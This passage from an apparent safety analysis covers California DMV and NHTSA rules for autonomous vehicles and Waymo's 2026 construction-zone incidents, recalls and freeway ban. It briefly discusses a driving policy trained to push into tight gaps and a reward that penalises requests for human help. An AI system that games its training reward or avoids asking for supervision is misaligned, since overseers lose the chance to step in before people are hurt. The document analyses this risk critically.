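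The DMV now requires a report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. This excludes many false alarms but may also exclude real dangers. For example, a policy that pushes into a tight gap because training rewarded doing so is arguably working as designed, so a takeover there might not have to be reported.

An application to deploy a driverless car must include its test miles, collisions, hard-braking events and immobilisations. It need not include a count of requests for remote help, but the safety case must describe how those requests arise, and the DMV can ask for more data. The DMV can grant the permit only if it finds that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which, as Covington points out, the rules do not define.

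Federal requirements are lighter. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires crash and defect reports. It encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments but does not require or approve them.

### Waymo and the California freeways

The DMV used its powers under the new rules against Waymo in November 2026, after a problem that Waymo had already tried once to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April when Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the May events happened because its software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

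Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated their software by 29 June. The remedy also allowed more remote assistance when a vehicle entered a construction zone. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from California freeways, effective 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV cited three vehicles that entered a construction closure on Highway 101. It also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280, where video showed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. It must prove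 that its vehicles can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can resume freeway driving in California. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision and concerned officers directing traffic by hand. Waymo had completed an update for it on 6 November.

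Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. That is weak evidence of safety, because eleven entries without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry, even if the entries were independent. The DMV did not have to wait for better figures, because its rules define an imminent hazard as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue before an investigation can finish.

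The July recall report does not mention a training reward, so these events are not evidence about supervision penalties. They are relevant to the first sub-claim of the merging case, because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane has no basis for requesting help with it. Waymo's June remedy included more human help, and a reward that penalised every request would have counted that help against the policy.
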